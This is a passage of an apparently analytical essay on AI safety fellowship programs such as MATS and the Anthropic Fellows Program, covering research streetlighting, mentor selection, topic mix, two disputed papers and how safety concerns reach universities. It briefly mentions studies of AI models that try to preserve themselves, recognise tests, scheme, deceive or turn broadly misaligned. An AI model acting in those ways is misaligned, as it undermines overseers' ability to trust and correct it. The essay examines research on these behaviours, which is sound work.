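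The mentor saw a conflict of interest between mentors and fellows. Even if a mentor wants fellows to think carefully, the fellows' careers benefit most from projects whose value other people can easily recognize. For the next cohort, the mentor therefore chose people who seemed happy to think for the whole program without feeling they had to produce something. It is not yet known how well this worked, but it shows that a mentor is free to run a stream this way. Someone who had considered applying to MATS replied that such streams were incredibly hard to find, because most mentors seemed to want help testing a specific hypothesis.

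This mentor's account is probably the most direct evidence for the charge, because it comes from someone inside the program who describes the pressure rather than inferring it. But it is also one person's impression of one poster session.

### What the fellows would otherwise have done

Tsvi's argument depends on what newcomers would do without a program. A three-month project on probes is a loss if they would otherwise be thinking hard about the core of the problem, but probably not if they would otherwise be writing software for an online shop.

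Rocket and colleagues asked fellows at the start of the winter 2023–24 program what they would most likely be doing if MATS didn't exist. The most common answer, from 24%, was independent alignment research without a mentor. Another 21% said they would be working at a technology company on something unrelated to alignment. Independent alignment research with a mentor was the answer from 13%, and another 13% said they would be taking classes.

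Only the 24%, about 15 of the 63 fellows, were clearly in the situation Tsvi described. Some of them might have used their independence to think from scratch, but others would have worked on much the same things as in MATS. One fellow wrote, "I'd be doing similar research but more independently and with less mentorship." For the fellows who would have been at a technology company, MATS added safety research that wouldn't otherwise have existed, even if some of it was streetlighting.

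These answers are predictions about only one winter. Tsvi was more concerned about people's habits over a whole career. Someone who would otherwise have spent that winter in class might have become an unusual theorist three years later. No program seems to have data that could test this.

In the same retrospective, fellows rated their own improvement on ten-point scales. The average gain was 1.93 points for breadth of knowledge, 1.53 for depth of technical skills, 1.35 for research taste and 1.25 for working out how a research project might reduce risk. If the program had taught people only to produce experiments, technical skills would probably have improved most. Self-ratings like these are weak evidence, and the smallest gain was in the skill that matters most for avoiding streetlighting, but fellows did report progress in it.

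### Who decides what MATS works on

Before Wentworth wrote his essay, Rocket and colleagues at MATS had warned that the program might unintentionally steer the whole field if it supported too many mentors with one style of research. Its winter 2023–24 cohort had about 60 fellows, in a field with an estimated 500 technical researchers.

When choosing mentors, MATS considered how much a research agenda was likely to reduce catastrophic risk and what trusted experts thought of it. It also considered what the field would learn from trying the agenda, including whether it might lead to a completely new approach, and what the mentor would do without the program. Someone with a good supply of PhD students, for example, might gain little from MATS.

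The process had become more formal by winter 2024–25, when 87 people applied to be mentors and asked for a total of 223 fellows, while MATS expected to have places for 80. MATS calls this a "chain of trust": staff choose advisors, advisors choose mentors, mentors choose fellows, and the fellows often choose their specific projects. MATS staff supervise each step, but they don't have to be experts in every kind of safety research.

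It worked like this:

1. MATS made a list of about 100 possible advisors and invited about 30 of them. Twelve were available. They came from safety nonprofits, the safety teams of AI companies, policy think tanks and organizations that fund AI safety work.
2. The advisors rated applicants from 0 to 10, mostly in fields they knew well. The median applicant had four reviewers, and all but one had at least three.
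3. MATS generally accepted applicants with an average rating of 7 or higher.
4. It also took some of those between 5 and 7 to make the research more varied, partly because it thought that its group of advisors might be biased. For neglected fields, it paid special attention to advisors who specialized in them.
5. It then decided how many fellows each mentor would get, using the advisors' recommendations and, for returning mentors, ratings from earlier fellows and research managers.

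The lower cutoff for unusual research helps protect against streetlighting, but an applicant whose agenda struck most advisors as hopeless would still fall below 5 and have little chance. The cutoff also affects only the choice of mentors. A mentor accepted for an unusual agenda may still choose fellows for their coding skills, and those fellows may still want a paper at the end.

Outsiders can't easily check how well the process works, because MATS keeps the advisors anonymous, though it published a breakdown of their fields and the kinds of organization they worked for. One reader objected that people can learn very little about a person's judgment from such statistics, and that MATS should either be more specific about its criteria or, ideally, name the advisors so that someone could be held responsible. In *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies*, Kidd defended anonymity by comparing the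 advisors to a scientific journal's reviewers, who can be more honest if nobody can retaliate. He wrote that the integrity of the process depends, as it does at a journal, on the editors, who in this case include the MATS team.

The comparison between MATS's mentor selection and journal peer review is reasonable but limited. A journal's readers can judge its reviewers by reading the papers they accepted. Outsiders can see which mentors MATS accepted but not the 87 applications, so they can't tell which research agendas it turned away.

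### Less interpretability, but not necessarily less streetlighting

MATS changed its mix of topics. Kidd gave each topic's share of fellows' research for winter 2023–24 and the plan for the following summer. The last row of the table is the share left over after the other rows.

| Topic | Winter 2023–24 | Planned for summer 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 44% | 35% |
| Evaluations and demonstrations | 18% | 17% |
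| Oversight and control | 17% | 27% |
| Everything else | 21% | 21% |

(Rocket and colleagues give a higher figure for interpretability in winter 2023–24, 52%, but it counts presentations at the end of the program and isn't comparable with these shares.)

MATS did not simply follow demand when it reduced interpretability's share of the program. Interpretability was still the most popular topic with both applicants and potential mentors when Kidd published the plan, but MATS had decided after the winter that it should not dominate the program so heavily. By one count, the change among mentors was smaller, from about 8 of 23 in the winter to 11 of 39 in the summer. But mentors can have very different numbers of fellows, so the share of fellows is a better measure of where MATS puts its resources.

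MATS went further in the same direction for winter 2024–25, accepting a smaller share of mentor applicants who worked on interpretability than of those who worked on evaluations or on oversight and control. The accepted interpretability mentors each got somewhat more fellows, which offset part of the change.

This is good evidence that MATS doesn't just give newcomers the topic they find most attractive, but weaker evidence against streetlighting. In the summer plan, almost all of the share that interpretability lost went to oversight and control, and the share for all other topics stayed at 21%. Work on oversight and control also consists mostly of experiments on current language models, which a fellow can finish and publish. Someone who agrees with Wentworth could therefore say that MATS had moved people from one form of streetlighting to another.

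However, MATS kept places for less tractable work. One of its five tracks in winter 2024–25, "agency," included agent foundations, the mathematical field described above. The winter 2023–24 mentors included Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of intelligent agents, and David Dalrymple, known as davidad, who works on AI systems with provable safety guarantees. Their inclusion suggests that producing papers was not the program's only aim.

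Kidd expects the balance to change again. He wrote that as AI systems take over more of the experimental work, mentors may value knowledge of strategy more. Theoretical ideas may also become easier to test, which would help the people who have them.

### Two disputed papers from Anthropic's fellows

Wentworth's critics and supporters mostly argue about whole research fields, but a dispute about the Anthropic Fellows Program concerned individual papers. An early round had produced about six papers, and a critic argued that two of them, neither on interpretability, were quite clearly not primarily about AI safety.

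*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* reports that models that reason before answering sometimes do worse on a problem when they reason for longer. One section discusses what this means for alignment and includes a result from a test of whether a model tries to preserve itself. The critic objected that most of the paper is not about alignment.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* presents a way to train a model on tasks without providing the right answers. The method looks for a set of answers that fit together well and trains the model on those. The critic thought few research topics could do more to make AI systems more capable, and noted that, according to the paper's abstract, the method can improve the training of frontier models.

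One defense of this paper is that its experiments made a model more truthful, helpful and harmless. The critic replied that the tests don't measure these things. The truthfulness test consists of questions about common misconceptions, so a model can do well through better factual recall. The test for helpfulness and harmlessness consists almost entirely of innocent requests, such as one for a medium-difficulty sudoku puzzle, and there is little reason to expect a harmful answer to any of them.

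Another defense is that the method could help people supervise AI systems on tasks too hard for people to check. The critic objected that a set of answers can be perfectly consistent and still express bad values. A different commenter explained how the method might still help. When people can't judge a task reliably, a model trained on their judgments may learn to exploit their mistakes. A method that needs no human judgments on hard tasks would avoid this if good behavior is the most natural way for the model to extend what it learned on easy tasks, and if the method finds the most natural extension. The commenter found the argument fairly plausible but called both assumptions sketchy.

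Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, didn't dispute the critic's description of the papers, but said it wouldn't bother him if one project in six produced a result that wasn't mainly about safety and another one in six was useful for both safety and capabilities. Research projects often turn into something other than what their authors planned. The inverse scaling work was part of a multi-year effort that Kwa considered strongly related to safety. He asked whether fellows who spend months on such a project and find something interesting that isn't about safety should publish nothing and have nothing to show for their fellowship. The findings that did bear on safety would then go unpublished too.

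Kwa added that the world invests about 30 times as much in AI capabilities as in safety, so a safety program that helps capabilities a little does limited harm. He would feel differently during a ten-year ban on capabilities research. The critic still thought applicants should know about the ratio in advance, since a fellow assigned to such a project might unexpectedly have to decide whether to refuse it.

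Kwa is right that fellows should publish a surprising result even if it isn't the one they were looking for. Choosing a project because it will be publishable is different, and the dispute contains no evidence that the fellows or their mentors did so with either paper. But Kwa's question shows how strong the pressure is, because he took it for granted that a fellow needs something to show after a few months. The same need drives Wentworth's story about Alice and Bob.

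The critic called the program's branding "safetywashing", meaning that it presented capabilities research as safety research, but later said the term wasn't meant to imply intent. A defender who knew several of the people involved was confident that they sincerely cared about safety, and thought the two papers probably did more good than harm. Another participant replied that an AI company's interests can influence the judgment of people there even if they have good intentions, and that readers should treat safety research from such a company with some suspicion. These positions are compatible because a mentor can sincerely care about safety and still be more likely to think of projects that the company would find useful.

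Six papers are too few to establish a rate for the program, and nobody seems to have done the same count for a larger program. A former MATS participant remembered several projects there that were purely about capabilities, but thought they were surely fewer than one in six and didn't know whether they had led to papers. The participant suggested that someone calculate the proportion from MATS's output. Even that number would be hard to interpret, because a few papers probably account for most of the value of safety research.

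### Anthropic's changing description of its program

Anthropic announced the program in 2024 as a pilot "to accelerate AI safety research and foster research talent", and it wanted every fellow to produce a paper in AI safety. It described the program's purpose in almost the same way for the May and July 2026 cohorts. It looked for people who were motivated by reducing catastrophic risks from advanced AI and would be interested in a full-time job at the company. By its own count, Anthropic had offered full-time jobs to over 40% of earlier fellows.

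In a later notice, which the University of Chicago passed on to its students, Anthropic stated the purpose as "to foster AI research and engineering talent", dropping the word "safety" and adding "engineering".

Anthropic changed the program as well as its description, saying it was expanding the program across its teams because the safety fellowship had been so successful. Safety became one of five workstreams, alongside security and the reinforcement learning, machine learning systems and economics tracks mentioned earlier.

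Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs, is a standard way to make models better at their tasks, and work on machine learning systems makes them faster or cheaper to run. Both can be useful for safety research, but they aren't safety research by default. Anthropic asks applicants which workstreams they prefer but considers them for all five unless there is a reason not to, so someone who applies out of concern about AI risk could be offered work on making models run more efficiently.

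Wentworth predicted that newcomers would drift toward whatever gives them results to show funders. Anthropic's change is somewhat different, because the company had a successful way of finding and testing new staff and extended it to other jobs it needed to fill. The safety stream continues, and if it has as many places as before, the expansion takes nothing from it directly. But a count of Anthropic fellows now includes people outside safety research, and a count of their papers will include work outside it too.

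MATS has also expanded in a different direction, adding two tracks for autumn 2026, one in biosecurity and one for people who want to found organizations or help the field grow. A fellow who does well in the founding track will presumably produce a new organization rather than a conference paper.

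## Have the programs carried safety concerns into university research?

The pressure on fellows to publish may also have a benefit. A conference paper can reach a professor who has never thought about AI safety, while a post on an AI safety forum mostly reaches people who already worry about AI. But the professor might use the paper's method and ignore the safety concerns that motivated it.

### What could spread to universities

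University researchers can most easily adopt a method or the software for it. The evidence would be university papers that cite fellows' work or use their tools. A university group might also take up a research question, such as whether a model can detect that it is being tested, and study it with its own methods. Ideas can also spread through people when fellows start PhDs, doctoral students join a program and bring ideas back, or professors write papers with fellows.

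Concern about catastrophic risk is harder to trace, because a researcher may study interpretability out of curiosity, and someone very worried about AI may work on something else. In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, one person reported working as a postdoc on "non-alignment topics" and thinking about alignment in their spare time. The best evidence would be academics who began giving catastrophic risk as a reason for their work only after they came across the programs' research.

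### Methods that universities already had

University researchers were studying the internal workings of language models before the first fellowships began. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, describe how this work developed in natural language processing (NLP), the part of computer science concerned with human language. By 2016, NLP researchers were publishing analyses of linguistic structure in neural networks. They held the first BlackboxNLP workshop on interpretability in 2018, and the ACL conference added a track on the subject in 2020.

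NLP researchers had already trained probes, looked for neurons that responded to sentiment or grammar, and done arithmetic with word vectors, a forerunner of steering. Some had also worked on sparse encodings, the idea behind SAEs. Much of what fellows brought to conferences in 2024 would therefore have looked familiar to an NLP professor. Circuit analysis was newer to the field because it came from research on image models.

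When they wrote the paper, Saphra was at Harvard and Wiegreffe was at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. They cite three of the fellows' papers. They cite the 2023 paper on SAEs when describing SAEs as a popular way to deal with neurons that respond to several concepts. They cite the transcoder paper as an example of research on circuits, and the refusal paper as an example of research that relies on adding directions together. None of the three citations concerns safety. A history of interpretability methods would naturally concentrate on methods, so this is weak evidence about academics in general.

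The transcoder paper also led to the work on single-cell models mentioned earlier, which applied the technique to biology. The refusal paper was harder to separate from its safety question, but Saphra and Wiegreffe used it without taking up that question. BlackboxNLP has since accepted a benchmark for SAEs, one of 28 full papers listed in its *Accepted Papers*. The benchmark's abstract introduces SAEs as a promising way to uncover interpretable features in language models.

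These few cases suggest that techniques spread more easily than safety questions, but a full search of the citations could show otherwise. It is also hard to know how much of the spread is due to the programs. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit Anthropic's 2023 results with starting the wave of research on SAEs. A university group that took up SAEs in 2024 might have done so even if no MATS fellow had worked on them.

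### How much safety is in the papers?

Conference readers who know nothing about the fellowships will mostly judge a paper by the problem it addresses. The table below sorts eight of the twelve confirmed papers by whether that problem concerns catastrophic risk, safety in general or neither. The table is only illustrative, and someone else might classify a few of the papers differently.

| Paper | Problem | Concern evident from the problem |
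|---|---|---|
| *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (ICLR 2024) | Finding directions that people can understand | Neither |
| *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (ICML 2024) | How a model compensates for a missing component | Neither |
| *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (NeurIPS 2024) | Tracing a computation through MLP layers | Neither |
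| *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (NeurIPS 2024) | How chat models decline harmful requests | Safety in general |
| *Do I Know This Entity?* (ICLR 2025) | Why a model admits ignorance or invents an answer | Safety in general |
| *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (ICML 2025) | Whether SAEs improve probes | Neither |
| *SAEBench* (ICML 2025) | Comparing SAEs on eight evaluations | Safety in general, in some evaluations |
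| *ContextBench* (ICLR 2026) | Finding text that makes a model misbehave | Safety in general |

None of the eight papers is mainly about catastrophic risk. SAEBench's test on hazardous biology and ContextBench's audit trigger come closest. The last column describes the subject of the research. It doesn't indicate the authors' motives, since they can still explain in an introduction why a technical problem matters for catastrophic risk. It also doesn't indicate a paper's value for safety, as the paper on probes showed.

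"Safety in general" includes concerns academics already had. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, by Roytburg and Miller, describes two largely parallel tracks of research, in which safety researchers concentrate on deception, scheming and existential risk, and ethics researchers on present harms such as social bias. SAEBench includes a test from each track, one on hazardous biology and one on gender bias. A university group that took up only the bias test would be continuing work that ethics researchers were already doing.

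Safety may be becoming more visible in paper titles. According to ML Anthology, Neel Nanda co-wrote 19 main-conference papers before 2026, two of which name a safety-related behavior in the title (refusal and hallucination). Two of his five papers at ICLR 2026 also do. One is the paper on models that recognize tests. The other, *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, is about models that start behaving badly in general after training on a narrow set of bad examples. Its first author, Anna Soligo, was a doctoral student at Imperial College London in 2025.

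This is better evidence that a safety question has reached a university than a citation for a technique would be. But Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan of Google DeepMind co-wrote the paper, so the question may have come from the company. It is also unconfirmed whether a fellowship was involved.

### Where the alumni went

MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. This figure is based on the subject of their work, so it could include doctoral students who study deception in language models, though many of these alumni are presumably at safety organizations and AI companies. None of the four programs reports how many of its alumni are at universities.

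About five months after the spring 2024 extension, MATS found that of 18 survey respondents, about four (22%) were pursuing a PhD, six (33%) were doing independent research and one (6%) was working at a technical safety organization. Some of those pursuing a PhD may have started it before the fellowship.

A later survey seems to suggest the opposite. In the unsigned analysis of MATS data, at least 83% of respondents in every cohort worked at an AI safety organization. But its categories overlap heavily, since 94% of respondents in the summer 2025 extension cohort supposedly worked at a safety organization and 100% at a frontier AI company. The text beside the table also gives a lower range for safety organizations, 50% to over 80%. The survey recorded whether people worked in academia, but the analysis doesn't report how many did.

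Some alumni brought their research back to a university. One told MATS in 2024 that they had returned to a PhD at Imperial and were trying to turn an idea from the fellowship into their PhD project. Another was in the first year of graduate school at Oxford, continuing research that had begun at MATS.

The clearest sign that the concern had spread is one alumnus's account of interesting more people at their university in alignment research. "Advisor is offering a course on safety next semester," the alumnus wrote. They thought MATS had brought this forward by more than six months and that it possibly wouldn't have happened otherwise. A course can reach students who would never apply to a fellowship, and it can continue after the alumnus graduates, but this account describes only one adviser.

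Some people also moved away from universities. One alumnus planned to pause a PhD indefinitely to join an alignment team at Anthropic. Another said that MATS had slightly hurt their relationship with their PhD supervisor because they had left for a while to do unrelated work. Of the 72 survey respondents, 20% already had a PhD. MATS also recruits academics directly. It advertised its summer 2026 program on a mailing list for corpus linguists, who study language through large collections of text, and told them that 80% of MATS alumni who graduated before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security.

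A student who returns to a university after a fellowship may interest colleagues in safety, but one who takes a company job leaves the university with one fewer person who cares about it. Higher pay at companies makes the second outcome more likely. The average computer science PhD stipend is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff, according to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in Transformer, an online publication about AI.

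Rejected applicants might also carry safety concerns into university research, since there are many more of them than fellows. A comment on Kidd's Effective Altruism Forum profile suggested that the best option for many of them may be a computer science PhD or a regular technology job. Nobody seems to have counted how many start a PhD, but if even a small share of the roughly 2,000 people MATS rejected for summer 2026 did, they could outnumber the fellows who go to universities.

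### Professors as co-authors

Some professors have worked with fellows directly. Max Tegmark of MIT, for example, co-wrote the paper on SAEs and probes. But he had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, an organization concerned with AI risk, years before MATS existed, so he isn't a good example of a fellowship persuading an academic to take up safety concerns.

ML Anthology lists Philip Torr of Oxford as a co-author of a NeurIPS 2025 paper with Nanda and Constantin Venhoff, who had worked on a MATS project. Torr and another co-author, Ashkan Khakzar, also helped organize a workshop at CVPR, a computer vision conference, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision* by Rott Shaham, Gandelsman and colleagues. The workshop brought the label "mechanistic interpretability" back to computer vision, where it started. None of this is evidence about anyone's view of catastrophic risk,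 since people can collaborate on a paper for very different reasons.

### "Reinventing" old methods

Some NLP researchers were annoyed when researchers from the safety community began to publish at conferences. Saphra and Wiegreffe collected their complaints. One professor wrote that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Others complained that people studying language models didn't engage with the ACL literature, or pointed out that a supposedly new finding was years old.

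Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute this to how the two communities developed. Many safety researchers entered the field from outside NLP, or outside machine learning altogether, because they believed AI posed an existential risk. MATS became "a key point of entry" for them. Until mid-2023, they mostly shared their findings on forums, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some argued against publishing at all, since others could use the findings to make AI more capable. NLP researchers often didn't know this work existed. Popular introductions for newcomers began their reading lists with work from 2021 or 2022, which left out most of what NLP researchers had done.

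The programs therefore helped both to cause the problem and to solve it. They trained people who hadn't read the older research, then encouraged many of them to publish where the researchers who had written it could object.

It is hard to measure who influenced whom because "mechanistic" interpretability has several meanings. In the narrowest sense, it means explaining a model's behavior through causes inside the model. It can also mean any study of a model's internals, anything the safety-linked community produces, or all interpretability research. Saphra and Wiegreffe found that NLP researchers had started using the label for their own work, partly to join the conversation and partly for practical reasons: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." The pizza refers to student groups at elite universities that discuss existential risk over meals.

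An NLP professor may describe a project as mechanistic interpretability because students want to work on it and funders will pay for it. Charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, have given millions of dollars for such research. A count of university papers with "mechanistic" in the title would therefore overstate how far the safety community's concerns have spread.

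*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) gives a more positive account, in which the clash led to a productive dialogue and both communities reconsidered their methods. It describes them as united by the goal of AI safety. That seems too generous, because Saphra and Wiegreffe describe mixed motives, including curiosity, social responsibility and the wish for better tools. The two papers also disagree about the label, which *Unboxing the Black Box* says academics haven't widely adopted.

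### Meeting at workshops

The two communities now meet at workshops attached to the big conferences. The first Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, at ICML 2024, received more than 140 submissions, according to the web page for the second, at NeurIPS 2025. More than 600 people attended the second, according to *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for a third at ICML 2026.

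Six of the 13 organizers of the 2025 Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop held positions at universities, two at Harvard and one each at Northeastern, Imperial, Berkeley and Oxford. Another was MATS's London director. The 2026 committee had six members, four of them at universities. Two of the six had come through programs described here. Andy Arditi, whose SPAR project became the refusal paper, was by then at Northeastern, and Iván Arcuschin had worked on a MATS project.

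Arditi is perhaps the best example of someone who took a fellowship project into academia. He became a PhD student and helped run a workshop where other academics present their work.

A university department can also treat success at such a workshop as an achievement. In *Top Paper Prize at the ICML 2024 Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (2024), Saarland University congratulated the researchers whose method for reading information from activations had won second prize.

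The organizers present safety as one of several reasons for the research. In their 2025 description, they wrote that understanding a model would help people "detect sophisticated adversarial or deceptive behavior", but they also appealed to curiosity about the scientific mysteries of machine learning. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno also cite both safety and scientific understanding. Neither text mentions catastrophe. This is a sensible way to attract a broad audience, and people can take part without accepting the case for catastrophic risk.

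A regional meeting in 2024 was similar. Its morning program, listed in NEMI's *New England Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Series*, included talks on research software and on how models combine skills, then a half-hour panel on how the field could help keep AI safe and beneficial.

Yonatan Belinkov of the Technion, a founder of BlackboxNLP, tried to bring the communities together from the NLP side. In 2023, he criticized a paper on controlling language models, by Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and others, for ignoring five years of related research. He also publicly invited mechanistic interpretability researchers to submit to NLP conferences, and BlackboxNLP held a panel with some of them that year. In 2024, he and Nanda co-wrote a NeurIPS paper with others on neurons that regulate a model's confidence. But Saphra and Wiegreffe found that the invitation to NLP conferences had mostly gone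 unanswered, and Nanda conceded this. One exception is the steering paper that Panickssery and colleagues presented at ACL in 2024.

### An academic supporter who wants less safety

Even academics who are enthusiastic about interpretability may not want it to depend on AI safety. Potts, a Stanford professor, calls interpretability one of his favorite research areas. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), he responds to objections he often hears. He wrote the piece for a meeting that Anthropic and Goodfire, an interpretability company, organized for university and industry researchers.

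He has an answer to most of the objections. He argues that neural networks aren't too complex to understand, because humans built them and they should be easier to study than living things. He also argues that interpretability has improved models, because studies of attention heads and internal representations have led to better designs. He finds it hardest to answer the objection that interpretability isn't helping with safety. He hopes it will in the long run, but wrote that he still had no success story to point to.

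Potts's example is a version of GPT-4o that became extremely sycophantic. People noticed the problem in the model's behavior, worked out the causes through informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit or a set of activations to find or fix it. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely mainly on teams of people and AI systems trying to make it misbehave, and would treat interpretability as a long-term investment for when such tests begin to fail.

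Potts wrote this in August 2025. Anthropic's use of steering in its tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 is closer to the success story he was looking for. But a simple steering vector was enough for those tests, so they offer little evidence that the more elaborate methods in the fellows' papers are useful.

To win over skeptical colleagues, Potts advised interpretability researchers to develop deeper theory, study phenomena that people care about, improve more models and "diversify away from AI safety". If they follow this advice, interpretability could grow in universities while safety, the concern that brought many fellows to the field, becomes less prominent. Saphra and Wiegreffe had imagined something similar in 2024. They thought the safety community might one day lose interest in mechanistic interpretability, and some of the funding would go with it, but other researchers would continue because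 they wanted to understand the tools they use.

### Is safety research too insular?

Transformer's article argues more broadly that AI safety researchers are a close group, with their own funders, training programs and forums, and that many of them live and work in the same few places. This lets them work quickly, but it also means that a few ideas can dominate and outsiders don't examine them enough. The article gives the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability as an example. It also discloses that its publisher's main funder is Coefficient Giving, one of the largest funders of AI safety work.

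For a long time, academics and safety researchers outside universities were content to keep apart. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, said that until recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Saphra compared their suspicion to what people feel toward someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". In 2023, Krueger listed the reasons he had heard for why safety researchers outside academia avoided its conferences: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and they were too busy. They also care about speed, and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research pointed out that even the fastest conferences take about three months.

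The fellowships directly address the second of Krueger's reasons by teaching fellows to write the papers. Academic attitudes have also changed, at least among students. Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic". The article doesn't show how much the fellowships contributed to this change, and the release of ChatGPT and general excitement about AI probably had a much larger effect.

Some of Transformer's readers thought the criticism was out of date. One pointed to the variety of organizations now working on safety, including universities and government institutes. Another mentioned grants from the UK's AI Security Institute and MATS's sponsorship of NeurIPS, and claimed that most MATS fellows publish at a main conference. That claim is doubtful, because in six of the nine cohorts in the unsigned analysis, fewer than half of the respondents reported a paper at a top-tier conference,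 even though successful alumni were probably more likely to respond. A reader who runs an AI safety program agreed with the article and thought the community spent too little time checking its reasoning and assumptions.

### Did conference review help?

Submitting to a conference brings in reviewers who don't know the authors and may not share their safety concerns. But those reviewers are often overworked. According to Transformer, so many have used ChatGPT to do their reviews that ICML added a statement condemning the practice. Reviewers also accept papers with weak claims. For example, ACL accepted Panickssery and colleagues' paper even though its sycophancy results don't fully support its main claim.

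The choice of conference also matters because general machine learning conferences draw reviewers from every part of the field, and a paper on SAEs may never reach one who remembers the early problems with probes. Saphra and Wiegreffe recount that by 2019, NLP researchers had found that poorly designed probes could appear to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. This taught them to insist on proper baselines. Fellows reached a similar conclusion about SAEs at ICML 2025, about two years after the first fellowship paper on them. An NLP reviewer might have asked for the comparison with ordinary probes earlier.

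The most important corrections to the SAE research came from other fellows and their mentors. Some of them had promoted SAEs themselves, which is a good sign of their honesty. Reviewers may have prompted the improved baselines in the paper on probes, but the researchers could also have improved them on their own. Expecting review probably had some effect too, because fellows who know that strangers will read their paper have a reason to run one more baseline.

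Reviewers mostly check technical claims. They can ask whether a feature really affects a model's output, but they don't need to decide whether future models will deceive people on purpose. An interpretability paper can therefore get through review at NeurIPS without anyone testing the assumption about catastrophic risk that motivated it. Transformer's article describes a group of researchers who have doubts about the argument that models will deceive people on purpose. They compare studies of scheming in AI systems with research on ape language 50 years ago, when scientists who badly wanted to find language in apes read too much into what they saw.
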